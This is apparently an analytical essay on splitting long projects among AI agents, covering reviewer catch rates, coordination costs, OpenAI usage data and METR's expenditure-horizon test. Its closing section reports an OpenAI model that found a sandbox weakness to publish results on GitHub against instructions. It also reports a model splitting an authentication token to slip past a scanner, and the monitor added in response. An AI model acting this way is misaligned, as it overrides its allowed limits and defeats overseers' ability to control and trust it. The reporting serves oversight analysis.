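The bigger problem with using agents as reviewers is that they miss failures. Splitting a project into smaller pieces can raise its chance of success only up to a limit, which depends on the share of failures the reviewer catches and the ratio of project length to the agent's horizon. For a 40-hour project to succeed 90% of the time, even with tiny pieces, the checks must catch 98.5% of failures at a 4-hour horizon, 94% at 16 hours and 76% at 64 hours. An AI reviewer that is too weak today may therefore be good enough for the same project in a year or two, when horizons are longer.

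But people tend to take on bigger projects when their tools improve. A 640-hour project at a 64-hour horizon needs a reviewer that catches 98.5% of failures, the same as a 40-hour project at a 4-hour horizon. A weak reviewer adds little even when the project is shorter than the horizon. At a 64-hour horizon, a reviewer that catches 20% of failures, about what Zheng and colleagues' verifier caught, raises the chance of success on the 40-hour project from 65% to 71%.

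### Whether very long projects are really short ones

So far the horizon has limited how much one agent can do in a single run. Cotra argued in March 2026 that this limit may stop mattering once agents can reliably handle a couple of weeks of work, because long projects are easier than short ones to split into smaller tasks.

Nobody could usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, since each action depends on the exact state of the code and everything tried before. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, has recognisable parts, but they keep affecting each other. For example, the person writing the game logic has to know how the graphics work. A month-long job often benefits from a design document and separate tickets, and several people can work on the parts in parallel. Projects that take years of labour nearly always split into milestones. One writer suspects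 that most software projects of many person-months are "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat".

If that is right, agents that consistently finish 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would divide the work and others would do the parts. They would rely on records, so no one would need to know the whole project.

Cotra's colleague Tom Cunningham suggests that the calendar time a large team needs may measure a task's difficulty better than the time one person needs alone. Counting the mentions of horses in *Anna Karenina* might take one reader ten hours, but 300 readers could do it in a couple of minutes. METR built its tasks to resist this kind of division, and they run up to about 20 hours, so team time and solo time have been nearly the same. For longer tasks the two could diverge quickly, and horizons measured in solo time might then rise sharply without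 a comparable increase in what agents can do within a single piece of work.

Some evidence already supported her view. Agents had written a browser and a C compiler and ported a large game, jobs that would take a person weeks or months, when the longest measured horizon was 12 hours. But these jobs had unusually precise specifications, as did the Bun port.

She doesn't expect the argument to work fully, because the parts of most projects have to agree with one another. People on a project make better decisions when they understand the larger aim, and tickets don't fully describe it. Dividing a six-month project into tickets that people could complete without that understanding might itself be a two-month task.

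In the cost model, that is a fixed overhead of about 20 minutes for every hour of work. If a person divides the project and checks the results carefully, delegation saves at most about a third of the time. An agent could divide the project instead, but that is a two-month planning task with no test suite, so the agent's horizon would still limit the project.

Agreement between parts also changes the best size. Suppose every pair of subtasks in a project has to be compared once, to make sure that file formats, names and assumptions match, and that each comparison takes a minute. With *n* subtasks there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A 400-hour project in 4-hour pieces has 100 subtasks and 4,950 pairs, which takes 82 hours. In 40-hour pieces it has 45 pairs, which takes 45 minutes. Adding this cost to the formula, with a 16-hour horizon, 15 minutes of fixed cost and 18 minutes of checking per hour,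 gives these results:

| Project length | Best length with no comparisons | Best length if every pair must agree | Human hours per finished hour if every pair must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 4.0 hours | 4.8 hours | 0.45 |
| 400 hours | 4.0 hours | 7.7 hours | 0.52 |
| 4,000 hours | 4.0 hours | 14 hours | 0.75 |

If the pieces of a project don't have to be compared with each other, the best subtask size doesn't depend on the project's length, which is what Cotra's argument requires. When every piece has to fit with every other, bigger projects need bigger subtasks, and so longer horizons. Most software is somewhere in between, because good design keeps the number of interacting pairs small. If the interface between the parts is settled, each piece may need to be compared only with the interface, which adds another fixed amount of work per subtask.

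The researcher's ablations are nearly independent, so a better agent doesn't much change how she should divide them. If she had a hundred more ablations, she would run more agents. Connecting the optimiser to the codebase resembles the browser game. She now has to find a place to split that job, but a longer horizon would let her delegate all of it.

### More agents or longer tasks

What people do as agents improve may differ from what the formula recommends. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes the unit of knowledge work changing from short chatbot exchanges to long tasks that an agent does alone. The company's figures for its own researchers show a rapid increase in parallel work but give less detail about the length of each task.

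OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous agent activity as one agent-workday. Before June 2026, the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than the people worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. By October, there were 5.7 per researcher per calendar day, up from 0.5 in May. That is equivalent to nearly two agents per researcher running day and night. The August and October figures have different denominators, so they aren't directly comparable.

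Agent use varies widely among researchers. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, by mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least sixteen. These counts are daily peaks and include subagents, which other agents start, according to OpenAI's September account. A researcher running sixteen agents may therefore have given out sixteen separate assignments, or one that an agent divided among fifteen others. Spending is also uneven, and the gap is widening. TechRadar reports that between September and October, daily spending on agents more than doubled at the 90th percentile and rose 62% for the median researcher.

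Agent hours per researcher grew elevenfold in five months. Over seven months, the horizon implied by OpenAI's success rates grew 2.6-fold, which would justify subtasks only about twice as long. Most of the growth in agent hours therefore probably came from running more agents, although running time isn't the same as task length, and agents may also have worked more slowly or repeated more failed attempts.

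Tasks seem to have become longer too, but OpenAI bases this on staff impressions and internal data and gives no distribution of lengths. OpenAI also sorted the text its agents generated by kind of work, and every kind grew between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of training runs. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. High-level planning remained a tiny share. So part of the growth is in small, frequent jobs, including the two with the highest success rates in the November report.

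If agents work no faster than people, checking 5.7 agent-workdays at 18 minutes per hour of work would take nearly 14 hours of a researcher's day. At three minutes per hour, it would take a little over two. Agents spend some of their hours waiting for experiments or reviewing other agents, which lowers these numbers, but they are also usually faster than people, which raises them. Researchers either check work very quickly or accept a good deal of it without looking closely.

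### A budget limit for open-ended work

Horizons describe tasks that an agent either finishes or fails. Much research has no such endpoint, because a training run can always be a little faster. In July, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon for work of this kind, counting computing for experiments, model usage and labour all in dollars. If *A*(*x*) is the agent's improvement after spending *x*, and a person needs *P* dollars for each 1% of improvement, the two achieve the same improvement at the expenditure horizon *x*\*, where

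$$A(x^*) = \frac{x^*}{P}$$

METR used the NanoGPT speedrun as its test. Entrants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, over 82 records, and developed Muon, an optimiser now in wide use. METR's estimate of *P* is rough. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together gave a 9.8% improvement. A language model estimated the effort from the code, and METR multiplied its lower estimates by 1.58 to match the contributors' accounts. Both methods lead to METR's figure of about 16 hours, or $2,500, per 1% improvement. The contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

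METR started its six models from record 78, a training time of about 86 seconds, and gave each one 32 GPUs and five days. It re-ran solutions reported as improvements at least 40 times to separate real gains from luck. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were only noise, and both models had horizons of zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

METR also calculated the horizons for two other values of *P*. The table adds the improvement the agent had made by each point, which is the horizon divided by *P*.

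| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: improvement | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work, and no run spent as much as $14,400. But the agents' progress did stall abruptly. GPT-5.5 had gained 0.92% after spending $2,300 and only 0.94% after $9,400. At the assumed human cost of $2,500 per 1%, a person would have gained another 2.8% for the extra $7,100.

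This limit works differently from a time horizon. If an agent fails half its four-hour tasks, the researcher can still get the work done by checking the results and then retrying the failures or cutting the tasks in half. Those steps don't help once the agent can't find any more improvements. METR compares research to apple-picking, where an agent picks the fruit within its reach faster and more cheaply than a person does, and then has nothing left to pick. A second agent that starts where the first stopped finds less, and ten agents on the same problem don't find ten times as much. A stronger model can find improvements that the first one couldn't, and a person can suggest somewhere new to look.

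A sensible budget is also smaller than the expenditure horizon. At the horizon, the agent has done as well as a person on average, so it achieved less with its last few hundred dollars than a person would have. It is better to stop when the agent and a person would achieve the same amount with the next dollar, which for GPT-5.5 must be below $2,300. If the researcher wants an agent to tune her new optimiser's settings, she could release $500 at a time, re-run the best result with several random seeds after each round, and stop when the gain per round falls below what she could achieve for the same money.

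She should also expect to discard some of the gains. The contest's maintainer judged about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50% of GPT-5.5's fit to merge. Other changes were too brittle, such as stopping training as soon as the model reached the target score. He liked GPT-5.5's faster data loader but called most of the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs".

The estimates may be too low, partly because the agents ran many inefficient experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. But METR thinks cheaper experiments wouldn't change the result much, because the agents had stopped improving. Agents also set some of the earlier records, so they had presumably already found some of the easier improvements. According to METR (2026), the leaderboard credited four recent records to agents by April. The Decoder notes that the test left out newer models such as Claude Opus 5,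 and that it measured agents working alone, though researchers usually work with them. The estimates could instead be too high if a developer trained its models on this contest, which would make them look better than they are on new problems.

If agents' returns no longer diminish faster than people's, the two curves never cross and there is no expenditure horizon. Agents would then be the cheaper choice at any budget, at least on problems with a clear score.

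### What longer runs mean for oversight

Before METR published these results, an OpenAI model built to work alone for very long periods had made a significant improvement in a version of the same contest that counts training steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model devised a new way of lowering the learning rate late in training, which six successive record entries later cited. The model was supposed to post its results only internally, on Slack. Instead, it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to block outside access, then published them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

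A check of the finished work would have passed this run, because the result was good. In another run, the model split an authentication token in two and reassembled it later so that a scanner wouldn't detect it. Each step can look acceptable even when the sequence as a whole isn't. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. It paused access to the model, trained it to remember its instructions, and added a monitor that watches the entire run and can stop it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor.

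Someone who delegates longer subtasks therefore needs to supervise the run as well as inspect its result. The user decides whether to resume after each alert, and some alerts were false alarms because OpenAI made its first version cautious. Longer runs will presumably produce more alerts. Part of the checking time would then still grow with subtask length even if software tested all the finished work, and the best subtask would stay well below 1.44 times the horizon.
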